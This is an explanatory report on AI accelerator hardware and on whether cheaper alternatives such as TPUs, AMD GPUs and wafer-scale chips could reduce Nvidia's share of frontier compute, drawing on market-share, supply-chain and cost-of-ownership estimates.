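# Could cheaper alternative AI hardware loosen the hold of a few GPU designers on frontier compute?

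## How frontier AI chips are made and what the alternatives are

Today's most capable AI models need very large amounts of computing power, called frontier compute. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that supply most of it, and a handful of other firms design almost all the rest. The question is whether cheaper chips of other kinds could change who can build such models. The answer matters for competition among chip companies, American export controls, and compute governance, which means regulating AI by controlling computing power or knowing who has it.

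### What the chips have to do

An accelerator is any chip built or adapted to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. This arithmetic is mostly matrix multiplication. A language model stores what it has learned as weights, billions of numbers in large tables, and to process text the chip multiplies the numbers that represent the text by one table after another. Most of the multiplications within a table can be done at the same time, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units does them far faster than an ordinary computer's general-purpose processor (CPU). Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one multiplication or one addition. To add up the computing power of different makes of chip, analysts often use the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's rated computing power as a multiple of that of one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip.

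Most accelerators are either GPUs or custom accelerators. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a programmable parallel chip originally designed to draw video-game images. Nvidia and AMD are the main sellers of GPUs for AI. A custom accelerator is a digital chip made only for AI, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. The two types overlap. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, points out that Nvidia's data-center GPUs have special circuits for deep learning, as TPUs do, but also have features for other work, such as genomics.

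Training a model and running it place different demands on a chip. Training creates the model by adjusting its weights, over weeks, on huge quantities of data. Inference is running the finished model. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides inference into two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole input at once, which resembles training and keeps the arithmetic units busy. In decode, the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip has to fetch weights from memory again for every token, which leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle.

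Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, performs up to 50 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and reads 22 terabytes a second from its memory, according to Nvidia's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* (2026). At that rate it can read 44 trillion 4-bit weights a second, so it has to use each weight for more than a thousand operations to stay busy. Generating one user's next token takes only two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip would spend most of its time waiting for memory. Operators reduce the waiting by serving many users in one batch. The chip then fetches each weight once for all of them, though it still has to read each user's conversation from memory separately.

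Ma and Patterson report that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, rose only 17-fold. Engineers call this growing gap the memory wall. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, concludes that memory is now the main constraint, rather than arithmetic. A cheap chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory may therefore be poor value.

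### From design to data center

Nvidia's Rubin accelerator, like any chip, began as a list of requirements. Its designers turned that list into an abstract model of the circuit, then used specialized software to turn the model into a physical layout. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, this process takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip. It also takes many people. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* lists 31,000 of the company's 42,000 employees as working in research and development.

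Even so, more firms work on design than on any other step. Besides Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the research group Epoch AI lists Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Groq, SambaNova, Huawei and Cambricon in its *AI Chip Components* data, and that list is not complete. Some of these companies get outside help. Broadcom has long been Google's partner on the TPU, and Amazon's in-house team works with the design firms Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. Nearly all of these companies only design their chips and pay others to make them.

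A foundry is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Its machines project a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material, chemicals etch the pattern into the material underneath, and the cycle repeats for each layer, through hundreds of steps in all. Each generation of the process has a name such as 5 nm or 3 nm, with smaller numbers for newer, denser generations. Engineers design a chip for one foundry's process from the start, using technical files that the foundry supplies, so they cannot simply move a finished layout to another foundry.

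TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Rubin on a 3 nm process. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites a 2024 statement by TSMC's leadership that 99% of the world's AI accelerators use its technology. Huawei, which relies on a separate manufacturing chain in China, is the main exception. To print the finest patterns, foundries depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Nikon and Canon, the other two big lithography firms, have no working EUV product.

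The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips connected by vertical wires through the silicon and sits right beside the processor. Rubin has eight stacks, with 288 gigabytes in total. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. It has become the most expensive part of an accelerator, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that it made up about two-thirds of component cost at the end of 2025. According to Ma and Patterson, HBM's price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while that of ordinary memory fell by nearly half from 2022 to 2025. All memory prices jumped in 2026, but they expect the two prices to keep diverging.

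Advanced packaging joins the processor and HBM on one base with very dense wiring. TSMC's version, CoWoS, sets the chips side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries the connections between them, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough wires into the space. Packaging also lets designers build a large processor from several smaller dies, the individual pieces cut from a wafer, which are less likely to contain a defect. Rubin, for example, has two compute dies. Epoch AI describes CoWoS capacity as essentially under TSMC's control, so the same company dominates two consecutive production steps. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 16 weeks pass between the making of the processor die and the shipment of the finished accelerator.

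Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. Nvidia's flagship system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs into one rack, and the first racks shipped in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Exame's *Nvidia mais que dobra receita de data centers* (2026). Inside the rack, each GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes a second with the others. These links matter because a large model does not fit on one chip, so its weights are spread over many chips that have to exchange intermediate results for every token. Buyers therefore tend to focus less on the price of a chip than on its total cost of ownership, which includes the chip, servers, networking, power and financing over the chip's life.

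Programmers also need software to use the hardware. Nvidia's is CUDA, a proprietary platform introduced in 2006 that runs only on Nvidia GPUs. More than half of Nvidia's engineers work on software, and the company says over 7.5 million developers use CUDA and its other tools. A rival chip needs equivalent software, and how much of a barrier that is depends a good deal on the customer.

### Three classes of alternative

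The alternatives closest to Nvidia's products are rival digital accelerators, including AMD's GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. They are meant to be cheaper because buyers avoid some of Nvidia's gross margin and don't pay for circuits that AI doesn't use. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's gross margin at 74.8% of revenue. But these rivals need the same physical ingredients as Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI places Google's sixth-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium2 on 5 nm processes and AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU on 3 nm, and all four use HBM and advanced packaging.

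A smaller group of digital designs is intended to work without HBM or advanced packaging. The aim is to cut costs by leaving out the most expensive component or the scarcest production step, and by using less time and energy to move data between chips. The usual method is to keep the weights in SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor die itself. The start-up Groq did this with chips of ordinary size. In its share-offering prospectus, Cerebras (2026) describes a more extreme version, a single chip that takes up a whole wafer and has 46,225 square millimeters of silicon, compared with about 1,600 for Nvidia's previous-generation B200.

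The memory figures show the tradeoffs of this approach. The wafer figures are Cerebras's own, and the others are ballpark numbers from Ma and Patterson.

| Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| One module of ordinary memory (DDR5) | 64 | 51 |
| One stack of HBM4 | 48 | 1,638 |
| One stack of High Bandwidth Flash (in development) | 512 | 1,638 (reading only) |
| On-chip memory of one Cerebras wafer | 44 | 21,000,000 |

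The wafer is extremely fast but holds very little data. A model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two Rubin GPUs but would need twelve wafers. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory of both Cerebras and Groq, and both companies had to add external memory. Leaving out HBM also doesn't end a designer's dependence on TSMC. Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO* quotes an earlier filing in which Cerebras said that it depended on TSMC for every wafer and had no formal long-term supply commitment from it. Nvidia has since adopted the design idea too, adding a low-latency inference chip under the Groq name to its Rubin platform in March 2026.

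High Bandwidth Flash only partly belongs in this group. SanDisk first proposed it, and SK Hynix, one of the three HBM makers, later joined in developing it. It would stack flash memory the way HBM stacks ordinary memory chips, for roughly ten times the capacity. Flash wears out when rewritten often and is slow at small reads, so it suits data that seldom changes, such as a model's weights, which stay fixed during inference, and large collections of web pages or code that the model consults. A system would still need some conventional memory next to the flash, and demand for HBM would fall but not end.

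Unconventional chips differ most from GPUs because they compute with analog currents, light, spikes or noise instead of ordinary digital arithmetic. They are meant to be cheaper because a physical process does the multiplication directly, which could save energy and might make the newest factories unnecessary. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* rates brain-inspired and optical chips as promising but not yet ready to run frontier-scale models in production, and predicts that light will be useful sooner for connecting chips than for computing.

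### Three meanings of loosening

"Loosening the concentration" of AI hardware can mean three things, and a cheaper chip might achieve one without the others.

One way to loosen the hold of a few GPU designers is through more competition among chip designers. Buyers could then get a frontier-grade accelerator from several firms, and Nvidia would have to cut its prices or improve its products to keep its customers. Rival digital accelerators could provide this competition, and to some extent already do.

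Dependence on a few factories is a separate problem from dependence on a few designers. If TPUs replaced every Nvidia GPU, the leading designer would change, but the industry would still rely on TSMC, three memory makers and ASML. The two problems interact, because a newcomer with an excellent design still has to find manufacturers with the capacity to build it. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months before, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts. A small designer has to get its HBM from the same three suppliers. Only a chip that needs different factories, or much less of what the current ones make, would reduce dependence on these factories.

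Most AI companies rent the machines they train on, typically from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The OECD describes deals in which a hyperscaler invests billions in an AI company and the AI company agrees to use its cloud. In November 2024, for example, Amazon invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic, which named Amazon's cloud its primary training partner. The OECD also says that hyperscalers have typically offered their custom accelerators only through their own clouds. A cheaper accelerator offered this way helps other AI companies only to the extent that the hyperscaler passes on the saving.

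Even much cheaper chips would be expensive at the scale frontier projects need. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the release price of an H100 at $34,000 and reports that frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. At that price, 100,000 chips cost $3.4 billion. An equally good chip at half the price would reduce the bill to $1.7 billion. That would save money for a company that could already afford the full amount, but a university or small start-up would still have to find $1.7 billion, before paying for the building, network or electricity.

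## Market and supply-chain data: who supplies AI computing power

Nvidia designed 62.5% of the AI computing power that the largest chip designers shipped between April and June 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. Google came second with 25.4%, followed by Amazon (4.6%), AMD (4.1%) and Huawei (3.2%). Other published figures for Nvidia range from about 60% to 90%, and estimates of its share of future contracts are much lower. The figures differ partly because they measure different things.

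### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

Chip companies seldom publish how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales mostly from financial data. For Nvidia, it takes the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing products, splits it among chip models using executives' remarks to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. Epoch AI could check its estimates against figures from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, for sales outside China through October 2025. The model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200), compared with Huang's 4 million, and 2.5 million newer Blackwell chips, compared with his 3 million.

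The estimate for Google takes more steps because Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom and doesn't report how many. Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's AI chip revenue, subtracts networking products to leave custom accelerators, which have made up roughly 65–70% of the total, and estimates Google's share of the rest, about 90% in 2025. It then divides by a price per TPU, based on component costs and an assumed profit margin for Broadcom. An error at any step carries through to the estimated number of TPUs.

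The main evidence for Amazon is a single disclosure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China.

Epoch AI then converts the chips into H100-equivalents, using their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. According to *AI Chip Sales*, the 90% confidence intervals mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI has also made large revisions, raising its estimate of TPU computing power by 36% in January 2026 and cutting its Trainium2 count from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March. The shares are probably all slightly too high because they leave out smaller designers, such as Meta, Microsoft and Cerebras.

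### The trend since 2022

Nvidia's share has barely changed since early 2024. The table's first three columns come from adding up the chips in a January 2026 version of Epoch AI's data, and the last column repeats the newer estimates.

| Share of computing power shipped (%) | Jan–Mar 2024 | Jul–Sep 2024 | Jul–Sep 2025 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62 | 61 | 61 | 62.5 |
| Google | 13 | 13 | 20 | 25.4 |
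| Amazon | 14 | 10 | 10 | 4.6 |
| AMD | 6 | 12 | 5 | 4.1 |
| Huawei | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 |

Amazon's earlier figures are too high because this version predates the cut in the Trainium2 count. With the lower count, Nvidia's share for July to September 2025 would be about 64%.

The data goes back to 2022 but covers only Nvidia and Google before 2024. Nvidia's share appears to drop from 84% at the end of 2023 to 62% one quarter later, but nearly all of that drop comes from adding AMD, Amazon and Huawei to the data. Counting only Nvidia and Google, Nvidia's share fell from 84% to 82% over that quarter and was 71% in the spring of 2026. Nvidia's overall share has still held up because Google's growth has mostly reduced the smaller designers' shares.

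*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A designer has to grow at that rate to keep its share, and AMD grew more slowly.

Google's expansion has continued. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026), Somala and You estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, and that the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips are more powerful. Google's share probably hasn't risen sharply from 25% since then. Epoch AI bases its TPU estimates on Broadcom's fiscal quarters, the third of which ended at the beginning of August. If Somala and You use the same quarters, the April-to-June figure already includes two of the three months. Broadcom expects its AI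 chip revenue to rise 30% in the following quarter, from $16.7 billion to $21.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

### How concentrated the market is

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. It runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. For April to June 2026 the sum is:

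62.5² + 25.4² + 4.6² + 4.1² + 3.2² = 3,906 + 645 + 21 + 17 + 10 ≈ 4,600

Under the 2023 US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, down from 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines. AI computing power is far above both thresholds, and about as concentrated as a market with 2.2 firms of equal size. The index for July to September 2024 was about 4,200, so Google's rise has not made the market any less concentrated.

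The uncertainty in the estimates makes little difference here. The index would be about 4,300 if Google shipped 1.5 times as much as Epoch AI estimates, and about 5,100 if it shipped only two-thirds as much. It would also take a lot of new competition to bring the index below the threshold. If Nvidia fell to 40%, Google stayed at 25% and seven other designers had 5% each, the index would still be 2,400.

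A more serious problem is that the calculation treats all these chips as rivals in one market. An AI company can buy Nvidia's or AMD's GPUs, but it usually has to rent TPUs and Trainium chips through Google's and Amazon's clouds. If Google's and Amazon's chips are excluded, Nvidia has 90% of the remaining market and the index is about 8,100. Excluding them is probably too strict, since a rented TPU can replace a rented GPU for some work, and Google began supplying TPUs directly to outside customers in 2026. Still, 4,600 may understate how few choices a buyer has.

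### Why published figures range from 60% to 90%

Nvidia's share rises from 62.5% to 90% if you exclude the chips that cloud companies design for themselves. The New York Times also estimates Nvidia's share of the chips in big AI projects at about 90%, according to Hindustan Times.

Nvidia's share is also higher when measured by spending instead of computing power. In Epoch AI's data for July to September 2025, Nvidia had 61% of the computing power but 77% of the spending on chips. An Nvidia B300 cost about $43,000, while Google paid Broadcom about $12,000 for a seventh-generation TPU. The two chips have similar ratings, 2.5 and 2.3 H100-equivalents, so Nvidia's chip cost more than three times as much per unit of computing power. Nvidia's profit margin accounts for part of this gap.

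Company accounts show a similar pattern. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $89 billion in the three months to July 2026, compared with quarterly revenue of $16.7 billion from AI chips at Broadcom and $8.5 billion from AMD's data-center business. Nvidia's share of the combined total was 78%. The comparison is rough because the quarters ended at slightly different times, Nvidia's and Broadcom's figures include networking equipment, and AMD's includes ordinary server processors. JPMorgan estimated that Nvidia took 83% of AI chip revenue over 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit.

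Rated speed can also understate what Nvidia's chips can do. Epoch AI's second measure, the Inference Performance Index, estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent with 262,000 tokens of earlier material in memory. The index accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of the rated computing power of all chips sold by mid-2026, but 73% of the capacity for this kind of inference. However, the index is calculated from specifications, and when Epoch AI compared it with measurements on the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput.

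| Measure | Period | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| Rated computing power shipped by five designers | April–June 2026 | 62.5% |
| Agentic inference capacity of all chips sold (Blackwell only) | to mid-2026 | 73% |
| Spending on chips from five designers | July–September 2025 | 77% |
| AI chip revenue (JPMorgan) | 2023–2025 | 83% |
| Rated computing power without Google's and Amazon's chips | April–June 2026 | 90% |

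The 62.5% figure is the most useful for judging who could supply a frontier developer, because it includes chips that developers can only rent. Revenue shares are better evidence of who has the money to fund research and to reserve factory capacity.

### What future contracts can predict

In November 2026 Michael Cembalest, a strategist at JPMorgan, estimated that Nvidia had 39% of future computing agreements with leading AI developers. He has since corrected this to 28%, according to Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026). The 39% isn't comparable with the figure of more than 80% for 2023–2025, which is Nvidia's share of all AI chip revenue, according to 东方财富网's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026). NDTV Profit nevertheless reported a fall from the earlier figure to 39%.

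That version covers deals for 2026 and later, measured in gigawatts of electrical power. Nvidia has 12.11 gigawatts, custom chips developed with Broadcom have 10, AMD's GPUs 8, Trainium 7, TPUs 6 and Cerebras 0.75. If the whole market reached these proportions, the concentration index would fall to about 2,100, which is less than half its present level but still above 1,800.

There are good reasons to doubt that it will. The sample consists of announced deals with AI labs and leaves out most of what the hyperscalers buy for themselves. Epoch AI puts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at probably fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Gigawatts are also a poor measure of computing power, since two systems that draw the same power can differ widely in output. Announced deals can also change. AMD's largest, for 6 gigawatts with OpenAI,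 stretches over several generations of chips, and the companies could delay or shrink it. The drop from 39% to 28% within about a week shows how much the result depends on which deals an analyst includes.

The contracts are better evidence of bargaining power. A lab that already runs its models on several kinds of chip can credibly threaten to place its next order elsewhere. Switching may be getting easier too. Cembalest cites one AI developer who said moving models to AMD's GPUs used to take six to twelve months and now takes three days, because newer AI models do the engineering. If that experience is typical, Nvidia's CUDA software protects the company from competitors much less than it used to.

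### Packaging, memory and the advantage of reserving early

Nvidia's rivals can honor these contracts only if they get enough capacity from the suppliers they share with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced 3–5 nm logic wafers that carry the processors. TSMC makes about 90% of those wafers and also supplies them to other customers, including Apple and Qualcomm, for phones. TSMC could probably have made more AI processors in 2025, but there wasn't enough packaging and memory to turn them into finished accelerators.

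All other chip designers shared less than a tenth of the year's supply, at most about 60,000 packaging wafers and $3.2 billion worth of HBM.

Reservations make it hard for a small designer to get more capacity. A supplier that builds a new packaging line or memory plant wants to know that someone will fill it, so it has reason to favor a buyer who promises to take the output for several years. Nvidia has made $390 billion in such supply and capacity commitments, while Epoch AI puts the whole 2025 HBM market at about $35 billion. A start-up without steady sales can't credibly make a multiyear commitment. If it did and its chip came six months late, it would have to pay for capacity it couldn't use, whereas Nvidia could give the slot to another product. Large companies can also afford to hold stock. Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that the part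 meant for data-center GPUs was mostly HBM.

Google, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom are also big enough to reserve capacity, so reservations protect the established designers as a group against newcomers. Nvidia still has an edge within that group, and Cembalest expects that AMD and Broadcom could gain if Nvidia became less able to secure memory and wafers. Big commitments also help pay for new plants, which can benefit everyone, but newcomers gain only if the large buyers leave some of the output unclaimed.

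Packaging capacity has grown quickly, but at a slowing rate. Analysts' estimates in Epoch AI's data put CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, with 90,000–110,000 expected at the end of 2026. Capacity therefore grew about 160% in 2024 and 90% in 2025, and is expected to grow about 40% in 2026. Newer chips provide more computing power per wafer, which partly offsets the slowdown.

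In late 2026, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI, and this year's jump in memory prices suggests that memory is the scarcest input. Rival accelerators do little to ease the memory shortage because they also use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Broadcom's newest packaging platform has room for up to 12 HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), compared with eight on Nvidia's Rubin.

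Advanced logic may also be getting scarce, because the newest accelerators have moved from 5 nm to 3 nm. The four big designers used about 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025. If all of those had been 3 nm wafers, they would have taken more than a quarter of the world's 3 nm output of around 1.4 million, before any growth in AI. This inference from 2025 volumes doesn't prove a shortage, but it weakens the case for chips that work without HBM or advanced packaging. Although these chips avoid the two scarcest inputs of 2025, any designer who wants to make them on 3 nm has to compete for wafers with Nvidia, Google and Apple.

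### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures are somewhat less direct than the sales data because Epoch AI infers who owns Nvidia's chips partly from Nvidia's remarks about how much of its revenue comes from the largest cloud companies.

Google owned the most AI computing power of any company, mainly because of its TPUs, according to Epoch AI. This makes Nvidia's strongest competitor by computing power also the largest owner of AI chips. When Google installs a TPU in its own data center instead of an Nvidia GPU, Nvidia loses a sale, but Google owns the computing power either way. Everyone else shares the remaining 29% of the world's supply, including smaller cloud companies, AI labs with their own data centers, governments, universities and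 nearly all Chinese firms.

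## Cost estimates: what a cheaper chip can save

Most of the price of a leading GPU is Nvidia's gross margin, which is what remains after production costs. The processor itself makes up only about 3% of the price. A rival can therefore save its customers far more by accepting a lower margin than by finding a cheaper way to do the arithmetic.

### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of Nvidia's previous-generation GPU. The chip reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000. The table uses $32,000, which gives the 80% gross margin that Epoch AI estimates.

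| Part of the price | Amount | Share of $32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (192 GB) | $2,900 | 9% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 3% |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 3% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 3% |
| Everything else (circuit board, power delivery, assembly, testing) | $500 | 2% |
| Nvidia's gross margin | $25,600 | 80% |

Two of these estimates are easy to retrace. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer, which has room for roughly 64 dies of this size. If 60% of them work, each good die costs about $440, and the B200 needs two. The chip also has 192 gigabytes of memory, at about $15 per gigabyte.

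The cost of packaging is harder to estimate because nobody publishes its price. Epoch AI estimates how much of TSMC's advanced packaging revenue comes from Nvidia and divides that by the number of Blackwell chips. A failed package also destroys the dies and memory inside it. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages work, so the loss per good chip could be from $420 to $1,700.

Errors of this size don't change the conclusion. If the price of HBM doubled, a B200 would cost about $10,000 to make, and Nvidia's margin at a price of $32,000 would still be 69%.

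Nvidia's company-wide margin is a little lower, at 74.8%, because it sells most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks whose other components probably earn lower margins. Some of that margin pays for research, software and sales staff. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported $9.2 billion of operating expenses on $115.8 billion of revenue. Of every $100 of revenue, about $25 went on production and $8 on operating expenses, leaving $67 of operating profit.

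Beyond the B200, Epoch AI has made similar estimates for all the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. At the end of 2025, memory made up 63% of their combined component cost, packaging 15%, logic dies about 13% and everything else 9%. Memory's share had risen from 52% in early 2024, and it would still be at least 54% under extreme assumptions about the other parts. The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

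### Lower margins and cheaper parts

Suppose a rival buys the same parts as Nvidia and builds an equally good chip, but settles for a 50% gross margin. Its price follows from a simple formula:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin) = $6,400 ÷ 0.5 = $12,800

The buyer saves 60% compared with a B200 at $32,000. If the rival took a 65% margin, its chip would sell for about $18,300, and the buyer would still save 43%.

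In practice, rivals probably pay more than Nvidia for parts. In *Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis study, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) assume that Nvidia pays $6.77 per gigabyte for the low-power memory for its CPUs, while AMD pays $8.70. If a rival paid the same premium for HBM, its components would cost about 18% more than Nvidia's. The price at a 50% margin would then be about $15,100, and the saving would fall from 60% to 53%.

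If logic dies cost nothing to make, a B200 would cost $900 less to produce. If Nvidia cut the price by the same amount, it would fall by 3%, or nearly 4% counting the dies lost in failed packages. Even if Nvidia cut the price in proportion to its costs, keeping its margin at 80%, the buyer would save only about 14%.

For rival digital accelerators, then, most of the possible saving comes from accepting a smaller margin than Nvidia's, so these chips can be cheaper without being technically better. But Nvidia can cut its prices too. If it sold a $32,000 B200 for 30% less, its gross margin would still be 71%.

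Digital chips without HBM and advanced packaging avoid 78% of the component cost, but they have to store data elsewhere. A Cerebras wafer holds 44 gigabytes. If Cerebras pays about $17,000 for a wafer, as Epoch AI assumes for Blackwell, that comes to nearly $390 per gigabyte, around 25 times the price of HBM, but the wafer delivers hundreds of times more memory bandwidth per dollar. The design can make sense for customers who pay extra for fast answers, but it is an expensive way to store a very large model.

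A less extreme option is to use cheaper conventional memory. Nvidia designed a chip called Rubin CPX for prefill, the phase of inference that depends least on memory speed. According to SemiAnalysis, its GDDR7 memory, a type common in graphics cards, cost less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM, and the chip didn't need advanced packaging. Based on the end-2025 averages, halving the memory cost and dropping advanced packaging would cut component cost by up to 46%. But the advantage didn't last, and Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia began to look at versions with HBM after conventional memory prices rose sharply while long-term contracts held HBM prices down.

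The case for savings is hardest to make for unconventional chips. Most of them replace the digital circuits that do the multiplication, so if they still need HBM, they can reduce only the 13% of component cost that goes to logic. They could also save electricity, but that is a small part of the total cost. A Rubin GPU draws up to 2,300 watts, which costs about 18 cents an hour at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts the full cost of owning and running that GPU at $3.57 an hour, so a chip that used no power would save about 5% of that cost in electricity, and it would also save on cooling and buildings. Developers aiming for thousandfold cost reductions would also have to replace the memory and most of the surrounding system.

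### Google's TPU compared with Nvidia's GPUs

*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), another SemiAnalysis study, gives the most detailed public estimate of what a rival accelerator saves. It compares the total cost of ownership of Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, with that of the GB200, a Blackwell GPU that Nvidia sells in complete racks. The study estimates that this cost is about 44% lower for Ironwood when Google is the owner. Ironwood's peak arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth are roughly 10% lower.

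Google gets this saving even though Broadcom earns a high margin on the TPU. Nvidia's margin is higher still, and it applies to the whole system, including the CPUs, network switches and cables.

Outside customers save less because Google adds a margin. Patel and colleagues estimated these customers' costs at up to about 30% below the GB200 and 41% below the newer GB300. They put Anthropic's rental price at $1.60 per chip-hour, or about $70,000 per chip over five years. That matches their estimate of $42 billion for the contract's 600,000 TPUs. Anthropic also agreed to buy 400,000 Ironwood chips outright, in finished racks worth about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. That is about twice what Google pays Broadcom for the chip alone.

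The study's larger claims depend on utilization, the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in real work. Patel and colleagues assumed 30% for a GB300 in training and calculated that Anthropic's rented TPUs would match the GB300's cost per useful operation at 19%. They then assumed that Anthropic could reach 40%, which would make each useful operation 52% cheaper than on the GB300. If both chips ran at 30%, the saving would be about 37%.

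The reasons given for the higher figure are that Anthropic employs former Google compiler experts and that Nvidia advertises peak speeds its chips can't sustain. But only Anthropic knows what utilization it gets.

In 2026 SemiAnalysis updated both cost estimates. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) put Google's cost for Ironwood at $1.03 per chip-hour, and the July study of Rubin put the GB200's at $1.84. Ironwood's cost is again 44% lower. The dollar amounts are less stable, since the 2025 rental price and discount together imply about $2.29 an hour for the GB200.

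A single new generation of Nvidia GPUs, Rubin, eliminated Ironwood's cost advantage per rated operation, even at the price Google pays. Rubin's hourly cost of $3.57 is 1.94 times that of the GB200, but Chu and colleagues report that it does about 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic, so each rated operation costs about 45% less. Ironwood costs 44% less per hour than the GB200 and does 10% less arithmetic, so each operation costs 38% less.

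Rated arithmetic is a crude measure, and Rubin is newer than Ironwood. Google's competing eighth generation consists of the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Before testing the 8i, Ibarra and colleagues predicted that it would compete with Rubin, partly because it can do 4-bit arithmetic directly, which Ironwood can't.

All of these ownership costs come from SemiAnalysis, which sells the full model to its clients. Broadcom's margin, contract prices for HBM, manufacturing yields and the discounts that big customers negotiate are private, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the main inputs. The 2025 and 2026 results match, but both came from the same firm's model, so this is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates would be. The estimates are probably good enough to show that Ironwood is substantially cheaper than a GB200 for Google, but not to settle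 whether an outside customer saves 20% or 40%.

### AMD and Amazon

AMD sells its chips openly, as Nvidia does, so its prices show what ordinary competition can achieve. Chu and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the capital cost of AMD's coming generation, which includes the MI450, would be $2.86 per GPU-hour for a hyperscaler, compared with $3.28 for Nvidia's Rubin. AMD's cost is 13% lower, far less than the 60% in the simple calculation above. Both estimates assume that the hardware lasts four years. Most operators count on five or six, but a longer life would lower both costs and leave their ratio about the same.

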